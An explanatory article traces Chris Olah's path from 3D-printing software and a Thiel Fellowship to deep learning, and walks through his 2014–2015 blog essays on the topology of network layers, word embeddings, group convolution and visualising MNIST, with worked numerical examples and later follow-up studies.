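# The origins of colah's blog: how Chris Olah came to write about deep learning

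## From 3D printing to deep learning: Olah's work before the blog

colah.github.io is the personal website of Christopher Olah, a Canadian machine-learning researcher. Under the title "colah's blog" it carries illustrated essays on neural networks, the kind of learning program behind most current artificial intelligence. Olah wrote most of them in 2014 and 2015, in his early twenties. On the site Olah describes his work as reverse engineering neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers call this interpretability: the study of what a trained network computes internally, and how. Olah worked on it at Google Brain, Google's neural-network research group, then led a team for it at OpenAI. He co-founded the online journal Distill and, in 2021, the AI company Anthropic.

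Olah has no university degree, and he came to machine learning from 3D printing. Most of what is publicly known about that route comes from Olah himself, mainly from *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in which he recalled events from up to eleven years earlier. Documents from the time support the outline of his account but show that a few of the dates are wrong.

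### Toronto, 2010 to 2012

In high school, Olah joined HackLab, a community technology space in Toronto. Around the time of the city's G20 summit, police raided the home of a HackLab member. Olah knew the man only slightly but began going to the bail hearings, and later took a year off university to attend the trial full time. The court acquitted the man of every charge.

Wiblin is wrong to say in his introduction that Olah dropped out in 2009, because the Toronto summit took place in June 2010. Olah says he was a first-year student when he started going to court, and the trial took place in the second year of the case, which puts his departure in 2011. His age also suggests that 2009 is too early. *Two new Thiel Fellows are Canadian*, in Maclean's, gives it as 19 in 2012, so he was 16 or 17 in 2009.

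During lulls in the case, which sometimes lasted months, Olah worked on 3D printers, machines that build objects layer by layer from a digital model. He first designed printers, then began a startup with a friend to make open-source software for designing the objects to print. He hoped that printers able to print both copies of themselves and a wide range of useful things would spread, and that anything printable could then be free to everyone. He designed a printable vacuum cleaner and worked on ways to make microscopes.

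### ImplicitCAD

The software was ImplicitCAD, a tool for programmatic computer-aided design (CAD). In most CAD programs, a person draws an object with a mouse. In programmatic CAD, the designer describes it in text, using variables and loops. ImplicitCAD's website gives the example of a key. A screwdriver of adjustable length needs only one variable, but a key that has to fit a lock depends on a list of pin heights, so the designer needs a programming language. Designers can also reuse designs written as text, test them automatically and keep them under version control.

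An older program, OpenSCAD, already worked this way, and ImplicitCAD borrowed its language, but Olah replaced the underlying geometry. Many CAD programs store a solid as a mesh of small flat polygons covering its surface. To join two meshes, a program has to find every place where their polygons intersect, then stitch the pieces together. ImplicitCAD instead stores a solid as a mathematical function that takes any point in space and returns a number, whose sign shows where the point lies relative to the solid. Keeter describes the convention in *Implicit kernels for solid modeling*, a survey of such systems that lists ImplicitCAD among the earlier work: the number is negative inside the solid, zero on its boundary, and positive outside.

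Combining shapes is then very easy. If f describes one shape and g another, min(f, g) describes their union, everything that lies in either shape, because the smaller of two numbers is negative exactly when at least one of them is. The intersection, the part the shapes share, is max(f, g), because the larger number is negative only when both are.

Two circles show how this goes. Both have radius 1; one has its centre at (0, 0) and the other at (1.5, 0). For each circle, take the distance from the point to the centre and subtract the radius:

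f(x, y) = √(x² + y²) − 1

g(x, y) = √((x − 1.5)² + y²) − 1

| Point | f | g | Union: min(f, g) | Intersection: max(f, g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0) | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25, inside | −0.25, inside |
| (0.75, 0.8) | about 0.10 | about 0.10 | about 0.10, outside | about 0.10, outside |
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | −1, inside | 0.5, outside |

The point (0.75, 0) is midway between the centres, in the overlap. The point (0.75, 0.8) is directly above it, in the notch where the two outlines meet, just outside both circles. The third point, the centre of the first circle, is in the union but not the intersection. The second circle can also be subtracted from the first with max(f, −g), because flipping the sign of g swaps its inside and outside. At (0, 0) this gives the larger of −1 and −0.5, which is −0.5, so the point remains in the shape.

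The notch also shows why a designer might want functions instead of polygons. Rounding off a sharp inner corner is awkward with a mesh. With functions, the designer only has to replace min with something slightly smaller wherever f and g have similar values. One common recipe (ImplicitCAD's own formula may differ) picks a rounding width k and, where f and g differ by less than k, subtracts (k − |f − g|)²/(4k) from the minimum. With k = 0.5, the value at (0.75, 0.8) falls by 0.125, from about 0.10 to about −0.03, so the point is now inside the smooth fillet that fills the notch.

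The sample program on ImplicitCAD's website demonstrates this. It takes five circles of radius 10, one in the middle and four around it. The outer circles' centres are 22 units from the middle one's, which leaves a gap of 2 units between the middle circle and each of the others. A union with a rounding of 8 joins all five into one smooth outline, and the program then stretches the outline upward into a solid 40 units high, twisting it on the way.

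Keeter also describes the drawbacks of representing solids as functions. A function gives no list of surfaces to draw, so a program has to search for the places where the sign changes, and the result works poorly with the many tools that expect a mesh. ImplicitCAD could convert its solids at the end, either into a mesh file or directly into G-code, the movement instructions that a printer follows. Hackaday's *ImplicitCAD programmatic CAD built with 3D printing in mind* (2016) judged that ImplicitCAD was much faster than OpenSCAD in many cases.

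Olah must have started the project by 31 October 2011, the upload date of its first release, *implicit 0.0.0* (2011), in the public package library for Haskell, the programming language he used. That date falls in the year he took off for the trial, which matches his own account. Hackaday says he started in early 2012, which may come from the date of the second release, *implicit 0.0.1* (2012), uploaded on 6 February 2012.

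### The Thiel Fellowship and a sceptical dinner guest

In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, which PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel had set up for people under 20 as an alternative to university. Under the terms in the Thiel Foundation's *Peter Thiel Announces 2012 Class of “20 Under 20” Thiel Fellows* (2012), each fellow would receive $100,000 over two years and mentoring from the foundation's network of entrepreneurs, investors and scientists. According to the announcement, which Maclean's reprinted in part, Olah aimed to use 3D printing "to reduce the scope of scarcity", and educational aids were among the things that anyone with a printer might make.

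Olah could now return to university or work on whatever he liked for two years, and he told 80,000 Hours that the choice was not difficult. He described it to other people as a delay, since university would still be there afterwards. He thinks the endorsement that came with the award mattered more than the money. The adults around him had opposed his leaving university for the trial, but they "totally came around" once a third party had put $100,000 behind him. He says that an unusual path frightens the people who care about you, and that an outside endorsement reassures them that you are doing something reasonable.

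Olah thinks nearly everyone who writes to him for advice should go to university, because few people work hard for years without outside pressure. The best sign he knows that someone can is that they have already finished a large project of their own. He also names drawbacks of skipping university that he didn't see at the time. University makes it much easier for a young person to find friends and partners, and almost every American work visa requires a degree. Because he had no visa, he spent the fellowship in Canada and only visited the San Francisco Bay Area. Living there might have given him more time with the other fellows.

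In 2012 or 2013 Olah had dinner with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, then a graduate student, with whom Olah later co-founded Anthropic. Olah pitched his plan to use open-source design tools to bring 3D printers to everyone and perhaps end scarcity. Karnofsky thought the project had little value in itself but was a great way for Olah to develop skills, which left Olah "very miffed".

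Olah now agrees with Karnofsky. He no longer remembers the exact argument, but he sees many reasons for doubt, including whether printers would ever become cheap and common enough. He also no longer believes that a lack of open-source design software held them back. A self-replicating printer might print 80% of its own parts, but builders had to buy the rest, which they called "vitamins". These were all the hard parts, so the rising percentage gave an illusion of progress. He says it took him a few years to see Karnofsky's remark as more than annoying. Olah found machine learning separately; Karnofsky had not suggested it as an alternative.

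### What a neural network is, and what happened in 2012

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of simple steps called layers. For a photograph, the first list holds the brightness and colour of every pixel, and the last might hold a score for each thing the picture could show, such as a cat, a barbell or a fire engine. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, called weights, adds another set of numbers to shift the result, and applies a simple non-linear function to each entry. A popular choice is a function that replaces every negative number with zero. Without a non-linear function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Deep learning means training networks that have several layers between input and output.

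The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless. A training program shows the network an example with a known answer, measures how wrong the output is, works out whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller, and adjusts every weight a little to reduce the error. It repeats this with one example after another, millions of times.

The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and outputs w times its input. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1. The output is 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error at this point as −16, so the error falls as w rises. Moving w against the slope by a tenth of that amount brings it to 2.6. The output becomes 5.2 and the error drops to 0.64. A few more steps bring w very close to 3. Real networks adjust millions of weights at once in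 this way, and the result is a very long list of numbers that works.

Researchers had studied such networks for decades, but most of the field was unconvinced. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered one in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Their network had about 60 million weights in eight layers and had learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures. The right category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The gap was startling because entrants had been improving in small steps. The network had also learned its own visual features, while the rival programs relied on features that experts had designed by hand. The result suggested that larger networks, with more data and faster chips, might bring similar gains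 on other problems. Many speech and language researchers soon adopted the method.

People had tried very hard to write programs that recognise objects or translate text, and had failed. Now a mechanical procedure was producing such programs, and nobody could explain how they worked. Olah told Wiblin that in any other field, you would expect it to be harder to build a machine that builds the system than to build the system yourself. Olah reasoned that the weights had to amount to some kind of computer program, and he wanted to know what that program was. He dwells on this more than on his other reasons for changing fields.

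### From Nielsen's seminar to Google

The others were more practical. His main collaborator on the 3D-printing work dropped out. He also knew Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer in Toronto who was working on a textbook about neural networks and ran a seminar series to practise for it. Olah attended, and recalls that this introduced him to the subject right after Krizhevsky's result, when the field was about to take off. Nielsen then took him on informally and for six months or a year treated him "like one of his grad students". Olah says that period matured him a great deal as a researcher.

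He says he made the switch about a year into the fellowship, which would be mid-2013, and his online activity is consistent with that. In December 2012 he was still planning work on the CAD program. In *Future of ImplicitCAD* (2012), a message to its mailing list, he asked for help with packaging and said he was preparing a version for Fedora Linux. He uploaded another release, *implicit 0.0.3* (2013), on 8 January. Others later continued the project, including Julia Longtin, who presented it at a programming conference in *ImplicitCAD* (2020).

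After his time with Nielsen, Olah began writing to laboratories to ask whether he could visit. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep-learning researcher in Montreal, had put out a call for PhD students, and Olah spent about a week writing an email asking to be considered. Bengio accepted him even though he had no undergraduate degree, but Olah did not go. He still recommends sending careful cold emails. He says nearly all the ones he now receives are terrible, so an email from someone who has read the recipient's papers and asks thoughtful questions about them can easily be the best of the week.

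He also visited research groups and gave talks on his own results, which he calls "very modestly interesting". He gave one of the talks at Google, where Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior engineers and a founder of Google Brain, offered him an internship that "went on and on and on" for two years. As Olah acknowledges, luck and timing mattered. The field was small and growing fast, and others got in without the usual credentials. Google Brain had about 30 people, and several of his colleagues had children his age. His fellow interns were PhD students much older than he was.

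Olah did some work on generative models, which produce new images or other data, and contributed a little to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Mostly he tried to find out what was going on inside neural networks, which very few people were studying then. His colleague Alex Mordvintsev, who was also studying this, made the discovery behind DeepDream, the hallucinatory pictures that Google published in 2015. Many of Olah's attempts failed. He says he also spent much of his time at Google writing blog posts about machine learning.

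The blog probably came slightly before the job. Olah had kept an older blog on WordPress, but the first major essay on colah.github.io, about neural networks and topology, is dated 6 April 2014 in a copy of its opening lines on Hatena Bookmark, a Japanese link-sharing service. It is less clear when his internship began. Wiblin says Olah spent four years at Google Brain, while Olah himself guesses five or six. He left for OpenAI in 2018, so four years would mean he started in 2014. Five or six would mean 2013 or 2012, which is too early to fit the months with Nielsen and the emails and visits that followed. Some later profiles say 2015, which would put the essay well before the internship. If 2014 is right, he may have written it while still on the Thiel money, or in his first weeks at Google.

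## The first major essay: neural network layers as changes of shape

Olah's *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) starts from the question that had drawn him into the field, which was what a trained network is really doing. To approach it, he used tiny networks. A network for photographs handles thousands of numbers at once, and nobody can picture a space with thousands of dimensions. But if every layer holds only two numbers, each example is a point on a flat page and a layer moves every point on the page, so Olah could draw the page before and after.

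The tiny networks had to sort points into two groups. The last step of such a network can only separate the groups with a straight line, so the earlier layers have to move the points until a straight line can separate them. The essay calls the arrangement of the data at a given layer a representation. One animation shows four hidden layers (the layers between input and output) unwinding two loosely entangled spirals until a line fits between them. Another network fails on spirals that are more tightly entangled. Olah notes that wider layers, with more numbers in each, would make both tasks easy.

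In these animations the page stretches and bends but never rips, and Olah asked what that rules out. This is a question for topology, the branch of mathematics that studies the properties of a shape that survive any amount of stretching and bending.

### Why these layers cannot cut or fold

A homeomorphism is a continuous mapping with a continuous inverse. It can't tear a shape, because it is continuous, and it can't fold a shape onto itself or glue parts together, because a mapping that sends two points to the same spot has no inverse. It can turn a circle into a long thin oval or a crinkled loop, but not into two circles or a line segment.

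The essay's theorem is about layers of the form tanh(Wx + b). Here x is the input, W the table of weights and b the shift. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that squashes any number into the range between −1 and 1, and the layer applies it to each entry separately. Each entry of the output comes from one "unit". The theorem says that a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs is a homeomorphism whenever W is invertible, meaning that some other table undoes the multiplication. The proof takes the layer one step at a time:

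1. Multiplying by W is continuous. Multiplying by the inverse of W undoes it, and that is continuous too.
2. Adding b is continuous, and subtracting b undoes it.
3. tanh is continuous and always rising, so every value between −1 and 1 comes from exactly one input. Its reverse, ½ ln((1 + y)/(1 − y)), is continuous on that range.

One homeomorphism followed by another is also a homeomorphism, so the whole layer is one, and so is any stack of such layers.

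If W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and b = (0, −1), multiplying the point (0.5, 0.2) by W gives (1.2, 0.7), adding b gives (1.2, −0.3), and applying tanh gives about (0.83, −0.29). Reversing the tanh, subtracting b and multiplying by the inverse of W, whose rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 2), recovers (0.5, 0.2). If the rows of W were (1, 2) and (2, 4), the layer could not be reversed, because the output for a point (x, y) would depend only on x + 2y, and the whole plane would collapse onto a single curve.

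### A disc inside a ring

Olah then built a dataset that exploits the theorem. Group A is the disc of points within 1/3 of the origin, and group B is the ring of points between 2/3 and 1 from the origin. He claims that no network of this kind, of any depth, can separate A from B unless some layer has at least three units.

Suppose first that every layer has two units and an invertible W. The network can distort the disc and the ring, but the image of B still surrounds the image of A. If a straight line had all of B on one side, everything B encloses, including A, would be on that side too, so no line can separate them.

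Now suppose that some W is not invertible, and take the first layer where this happens. Before this layer, B still surrounds A. The layer flattens the page along some direction, so each line in that direction collapses to a single point. Any such line through a point of A also crosses the surrounding ring, so that point of A lands on a point of B, and no later layer can separate them. A layer with only one unit flattens the page in the same way.

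Olah trained a network with one hidden layer of two units on this data, and it got stuck at about 80% accuracy. Always answering "B" would score higher, at 83%, if the points were spread evenly over the two regions, because B covers five times the area of A.

The essay also has a version on a line, which is easier to check by hand. A is now the interval from −1/3 to 1/3, and B consists of the two intervals from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. One tanh unit only rises or only falls along the line, so A always ends up between the two halves of B. Two units are enough. In Olah's trained network one unit switched on at about x = −1/2 and the other at about x = 1/2, and a point is in A when the first is on and the second is off. With weights of 10, for example, the units are tanh(10(x + 1/2)) and tanh(10(x − 1/2)):

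| x | Group | First unit | Second unit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2/3 | B | −0.93 | −1.00 | 0.07 |
| −1/3 | A | 0.93 | −1.00 | 1.93 |
| 0 | A | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/3 | A | 1.00 | −0.93 | 1.93 |
| 2/3 | B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The difference is near 2 throughout A and near 0 throughout B. With the first unit's value on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis, the data lie along a bent curve, and a straight line can separate the bend, which contains A, from the rest of the curve.

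A third unit does the same for the disc. The three units can face directions 120 degrees apart, with each switching off where a point is more than 1/3 of the way out in its direction. The three edges form a triangle around the disc. With weights of 10 again, the three outputs add up to about 2 or more everywhere in A and less than 1.1 everywhere in B, so a flat plane in the three-dimensional space of outputs separates the groups.

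The same difficulty arises in three dimensions. A network whose layers have only three units cannot separate two linked rings; it needs a fourth dimension. Olah also proved that, if the weight matrix W is invertible and the layer has more than one unit, the change from input to output can happen gradually, with a homeomorphism at every moment, though some units may have to swap places. Therefore, if a network separates two loops using only three-unit layers, the loops were never linked. Olah wondered whether networks could compete with existing programs for deciding whether loops are linked.

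### Whether real data are tangled

To connect the theorem about a disc and a ring to photographs, Olah relied on the manifold hypothesis. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional counterpart, and the hypothesis is that natural data lie near manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. A 28-by-28-pixel image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. As the object in a picture gradually moves sideways, or the light on it dims, the image traces a continuous curve through the space. If the hypothesis holds, a classifier's task is to separate tangled manifolds, such as those of dog pictures and cat pictures.

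Olah doubted that cat pictures completely surround dog pictures. He thought that higher-dimensional relatives of linked rings were more plausible in real data, but had no example. He also saw that tangles might not matter much, because a network can stretch the tangled part very thin and misclassify only the few examples that fall there. If one picture in a thousand falls there, accuracy drops by at most 0.1 percentage points. Olah's intuition was that training a network to cheat like this would end in a poor solution, but he conceded that anyone who only wanted accurate answers might not care.

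By the end of the essay he had come to doubt standard layers. He sketched a layer that would learn a field of arrows and push the data along them. He also suspected that requiring a network to make classes separable by a straight line was too demanding. As an alternative, he tested the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new example the label most common among the training examples closest to it. He trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, until they misread 1% of the test images. Then he removed the final layer and applied the nearest-neighbour method to the output of the layer before it. The error consistently fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, or 10 to 20 of the 10,000 test images.

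When Olah trained networks for nearest-neighbour classification from the start, the error rose to 4–5%. He had put little effort into tuning them and still liked the approach for aesthetic reasons. Judging by these error rates, though, the straight line helped training more than one would expect from his argument.

Publishing a failed experiment was consistent with Olah's closing note, where he describes the post as a developing project and "an experiment in doing research openly", and invites readers to comment or send corrections through GitHub. He thanks Yoshua Bengio and Michael Nielsen, whom he got to know as he entered the field, as well as Dario Amodei, Eliana Lorch, Jacob Steinhardt and Tamsyn Waterhouse.

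### Units that fold

Olah acknowledges in a parenthesis that the theorem does not cover ReLU, the popular function used in Krizhevsky's network, which turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU sends −1, −5 and −100 all to 0, so it cannot be reversed, and a layer of ReLU units can collapse a whole region of space to a point.

The claim about the disc and the ring does not follow for units that can fold the page, and it is false for some of them. For example, a layer of two units that compute |x| and |y| folds the page into one quarter of itself. The sum |x| + |y| is at most 0.47 in the disc and at least 0.67 in the ring, so a straight line separates them after this single layer.

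Olah's conclusion about narrow networks also holds for ReLU. Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, considered networks that take in n numbers, with n at least 2, and have no hidden layer wider than n. Johnson proved that, for any output value, every connected piece of the set of inputs that produce it extends to infinity. The theorem covers any uniformly continuous activation function that reversible functions can approximate as closely as desired across all inputs. ReLU qualifies because a very slight change to its flat half makes it reversible, but the absolute value does not because no small change removes its fold.

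Olah's claim for ReLU follows by contradiction. Suppose a network with two-unit layers gave every point of A a score above some threshold and every point of B a score below it. There is a path from the disc's centre to infinity along which every point has the same score as the centre. That path has to cross the ring, so some point of B has the same score as the centre, which is in A. This contradicts the assumption that the threshold separates A from B.

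Johnson also ran the experiment on a cluster of points inside a ring. A network with six hidden layers of two units each narrowed the gap in its boundary around the cluster but could not close it. A network with one hidden layer of three units easily formed a closed boundary in the shape of a rounded triangle.

### Counting holes, layer by layer

Olah had reasoned about what layers can do. *Topology of deep neural networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) examines what trained networks actually do, using Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc and a ring each have one piece, but only the ring has a loop. Real data are scattered points, so the method, called persistent homology, joins points that are closer than a chosen scale, counts the resulting pieces and holes, and checks which ones persist as the scale grows.

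Naitzat and colleagues built three artificial datasets: nine discs set into the holes of a larger disc, nine pairs of interlocked solid rings, and nine nests of spheres inside spheres. For each network design, they trained at least 30 networks until the error on new points was around 0.01%. The number of pieces and holes in each group fell from layer to layer, nearly always to a single piece without holes. Most of the change came in the later layers, and the interlocked rings took longest. ReLU networks simplified the data fastest and tanh networks slowest. They suggest this is one reason ReLU works better in practice.

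They name Olah's essay as their inspiration, but say it "stopped short of making the leap to topology-changing maps". *Topological Deep Learning* (2021) likewise traces the "earliest hints" of its approach to him. *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations* (Shahidullah, 2022), a much smaller study, also found that early layers roughly preserved the shape of the data and deeper ones changed it.

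The tanh networks made slow progress, even though by Olah's theorem a tanh layer with an invertible W should not change topology at all. Naitzat and colleagues cite rounding as an explanation. In a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, tanh of anything above about 3.5 rounds to exactly 1, so different inputs merge. Their method of measuring topology may also contribute. It links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, so nine discs pushed close enough together would count as one piece even if they never touched.

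Real data were harder. For the handwritten zeros in MNIST, the total count of pieces, loops and hollows changed as follows at the finest scale they report:

| Type of unit | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 525 | 356 | 145 | 30 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU (slopes gently below zero) | 525 | 182 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 106 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The trend is clear, but the starting figure depends on the scale. The same zeros start at 6 at a coarser scale and at 1 at the coarsest, which leaves nothing to simplify. Nobody knows which scale is right for handwriting.

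These networks are also evidence about Olah's doubt about real data. They took in 50 numbers per image and had hidden layers of only 10 units, so by Johnson's theorem none of them could draw a closed boundary around the zeros. Naitzat and colleagues considered a network well trained on real data if it reached 95% to 98% accuracy. That is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "not a zero" would score about 90%. Still, whatever caused the remaining errors, the networks could mostly tell zeros from other digits without enclosing them.

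### Olah's verdict, and the return of curved shapes

In May 2025, Olah joined a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News about *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), a blog post that built on his essay. He wrote that he had tried hard to make topology work, including in his follow-up posts on MNIST and on visualising representations. It had been useful in places, but after a decade "I just haven't gotten that much traction out of it".

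Olah had found two other ideas more useful. One was the linear representation hypothesis, that concepts correspond to directions in a network's representations. For example, the further a layer's output lies along the "dog" direction, the more strongly the network has detected a dog. The other was circuits, which are networks of such concepts connected by weights, as when detectors for ears and snouts feed a detector for dogs.

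Topology would miss this because a homeomorphism can bend a straight line into any curve and stretch any distance. A topological description therefore leaves out direction and length, which are what the linear hypothesis is about. Another commenter made much the same objection, that networks have to compare things and need distances to do so.

Olah added that linear representations "aren't necessarily in tension with the manifold hypothesis", and five months later he co-authored a paper showing how the two can fit together. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. They found that the model represents this count along a twisting curve, most of it within six dimensions of the model's much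 larger internal space. Ten directions, each active for a range of counts, approximate the curve. When the researchers moved the representation to a different point on the curve, the model's line breaks changed accordingly. Near the end of the computation, the model represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't, which is the kind of separation that training pushed Olah's tiny networks towards in 2014.

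The interpretability company Goodfire has gone further and argues that directions alone are often the wrong unit. Two of its papers from May 2026 look at curves instead. *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small model trained to predict images of a car in a valley. The car's position lay along a curve in the model's representations. Moving along the curve made the predicted car roll smoothly over the hills, while following a straight path between two points on it gave garbled images or made the car jump. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* examines sparse autoencoders, which break a representation down into a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction tended to cover only part of a curve, but grouping directions that were active in related patterns recovered whole curved shapes in the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

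All of this work is geometry, which deals with distance and curvature, but some researchers also use topology in the strict sense. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) followed four language models through additional training on helpful or harmless answers. The pieces and loops in the models' representations changed most in the early steps and then settled. In three of the models, this happened while the rate of refusing harmful requests stayed at about 2% to 3%, so the method detected a change that this test of behaviour missed. Simpler measures, such as the average distance between points, also detected the early burst. The loops kept changing after those measures had returned to normal, but Malhotra and colleagues have not yet shown what effect this later change has.

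## Making representations visible: the posts of July 2014 to January 2015

Olah could plot everything in the topology essay because the networks were tiny. Over the next nine months he looked for ways to see what larger layers do to data, starting with words.

### Words as points

Before a network can process text, a program has to turn each word into a list of numbers. The simplest list has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word being represented and a 0 everywhere else. This puts all words equally far apart. A word embedding replaces this list with a much shorter one, typically a few hundred numbers long, which the network looks up in a table. The entries in the table are weights, so training adjusts them along with the network's other weights.

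In his July 2014 post on natural language processing (NLP), *Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations*, Olah explained embeddings through a simple task. The network receives five words in a row and has to classify them as a real phrase, such as "cat sat on the mat", or one with a random word swapped in, such as "cat sat song the mat".

The network learns which words are similar without being given their meanings. Suppose "the soup is very hot" and "the stew is very hot" both occur in real text. If "soup" and "stew" have similar numbers, the later layers will give both phrases a similar score, so learning one phrase helps with the other. Training therefore makes the numbers for words that appear in similar contexts more alike.

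Differences between words can carry meaning too, as Tomas Mikolov and colleagues had found in 2013. If v(word) is a word's list of numbers, then

v(woman) − v(man) ≈ v(queen) − v(king)

Suppose, in two dimensions, that "man" is at (2, 1), "woman" at (2, 4), "king" at (7, 1) and "queen" at (7.2, 3.9). Going from "man" to "woman" means adding (0, 3). Adding (0, 3) to "king" gives (7, 4), and the nearest word is "queen". Real embeddings are less tidy, and programs that run this test usually exclude the three words in the question because the nearest word is often the one they started from.

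In *Visualizing Representations* (January 2015), Olah used such differences to measure how people write. He searched word vectors that Stanford researchers had trained on Wikipedia for the words furthest along the direction from "woman" to "man". Words about the military, leadership and sport were at the masculine end, and words about pregnancy, romance and healthcare were at the other. He stressed that this reflects culture, not anything intrinsic to the words, and that a different body of text would give different results.

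In the July post, Olah was most interested in how different tasks could share a representation. Researchers had placed English and Chinese words in one space by training known translations to be close together. Pairs of translations they had not supplied ended up close together as well. Another network placed photographs in the same space as words, so that pictures of cats landed near "cat". The training task for word embeddings required only a judgement on five words, and Olah presented the embeddings' useful properties as by-products. The Chinese blogger ZH奶酪 also picked out this remark in *【阅读笔记】Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations*.

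Olah's answer to why deep learning works was that a network trained on one task has to find a good way to represent its data, and that this representation makes other tasks easier. In his view, good representations emerge from training a stack of layers, without anyone designing them.

### Did any of this need deep networks?

An AI researcher working on word vectors objected within weeks. *More Distributed Vectors* (2014), a blog post of 15 July, praises Olah's explanation but complains that it "perpetuates the confusing view" that such vectors are necessarily deep learning. The trend was toward simpler networks, because they train faster and can learn from more text. The researcher's own group used no neural training. It gave each word a random vector and added these together to build the final vectors. The results seemed close to those of word2vec, Google's popular embedding program, though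 the group had not yet run a direct comparison. The point about depth hardly depends on that comparison, because word2vec itself has no stack of non-linear layers.

Christopher Manning, a language-processing researcher, made much the same point in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015). Deep learning had brought dramatic gains in speech and vision. Google, for instance, had just cut the errors in its voicemail transcripts by 49%. The gains in language were more modest, and Manning thought they had come less from "true Deep Learning" than from word vectors. He did not consider word2vec or his own group's GloVe, the source of Olah's Wikipedia vectors, to be deep models.

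The objection is right about Olah's main example. If a shallow program can produce good word vectors, those vectors can't show why depth helps. The objection is weaker against his broader claim about layered models. Manning himself expected depth to prove useful for language, as it since has, and saw early signs of this in a translation system by Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Olah had already turned to that system in January 2015, after conceding that his word examples came from "simple contrived tasks that we don't actually care about".

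### Reusing one detector

The network in the July post looks up all five words in the same table, regardless of their position in the phrase. Two other posts from that month explain how networks for images use fewer weights in a similar way, through convolution, which applies one small detector at every position in the image. For example, a detector that subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of the pixel to its right turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 into 0, 1, 0, −1, marking where the row turns bright and where it turns dark again. A layer that connected every pixel of a 28-by-28 image to 784 units would need 614,656 weights, while a 3-by-3 detector needs nine.

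In December 2014 Olah extended convolution from positions to groups. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the eight rotations and reflections that leave a square looking the same. Ordinary convolution multiplies f(a) by g(b) and adds up the products for every pair of shifts where a + b = c. Olah replaced the addition of shifts with the group's own way of combining operations:

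(f ∗ g)(c) = Σ f(a) g(b), over all pairs with ab = c

For example, suppose someone turns a square by 90 degrees with probability 1/2, or else leaves it alone, and then does the same again. A total turn of 90 degrees can happen in two ways, each with probability 1/4, so its probability is 1/2. Applied to images, the same formula lets a network use one detector at several angles as well as at every position.

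### Digits in 784 dimensions

Olah opened *Visualizing MNIST* (October 2014) by writing, "At some fundamental level, no one understands machine learning." He blamed this on people's inability to picture more than three dimensions. In the acknowledgements, he thanked Google for hosting him as an intern while he wrote the post, so the later profiles that date his arrival at Google to 2015 are wrong.

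Each MNIST image has 784 pixels, and each pixel's darkness is a number from 0 to 1, so every image is a point in a 784-dimensional cube. The crudest way to look at this cube is to pick two pixels and plot every image by their values. A lucky choice of pixels separates many of the zeros from the nines, but Olah thought such insights fragile.

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives every pixel a weight and adds up the weighted values to get a single score per image, choosing the weights that spread the scores out the most. This score is the image's position on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread. On MNIST, the ones go to the left and the zeros to the right, but many of the other digits overlap. PCA views the cube from one fixed angle, so images that differ only along the line of sight land on the same spot.

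Olah then tried to preserve distances instead, with a method that acts as if a spring joined each pair of points. Each spring's natural length is the distance between two images in the original space, and the points settle where the springs are least strained. Part of the problem was that the original distances did not separate similar images from different ones well. Two similar digits were 4.53 apart, while two very different ones were 12.0 apart, less than three times as far. Similar images can differ slightly in many pixels, and these small differences add up.

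The method he found most revealing, t-SNE, concentrates on neighbours. Olah left out the mathematics, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton had published in 2008. It works like this:

1. In the original space, give each pair of points a weight p, large for close neighbours and almost zero for distant points. The program adjusts the size of each point's neighbourhood so that every point has roughly the same number of neighbours.
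2. Scatter the points on a page and give each pair a second weight q, proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d is their distance on the page.
3. Move the points to reduce the sum of p log(p/q) over all pairs.

The sum is large when p is large and q is small, that is, when true neighbours are far apart on the page. Placing two points that aren't neighbours close together adds much less to the sum. Because 1/(1 + d²) falls slowly with distance, there is room on the page for the clusters to spread out.

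On MNIST this gives clear clusters, mostly one per digit. The ones are even ordered by slant, from leaning forward to leaning slightly back. But in one run a group of sixes got stuck between the zeros and split them into two clusters, which could mislead a reader into thinking there are two kinds of zero.

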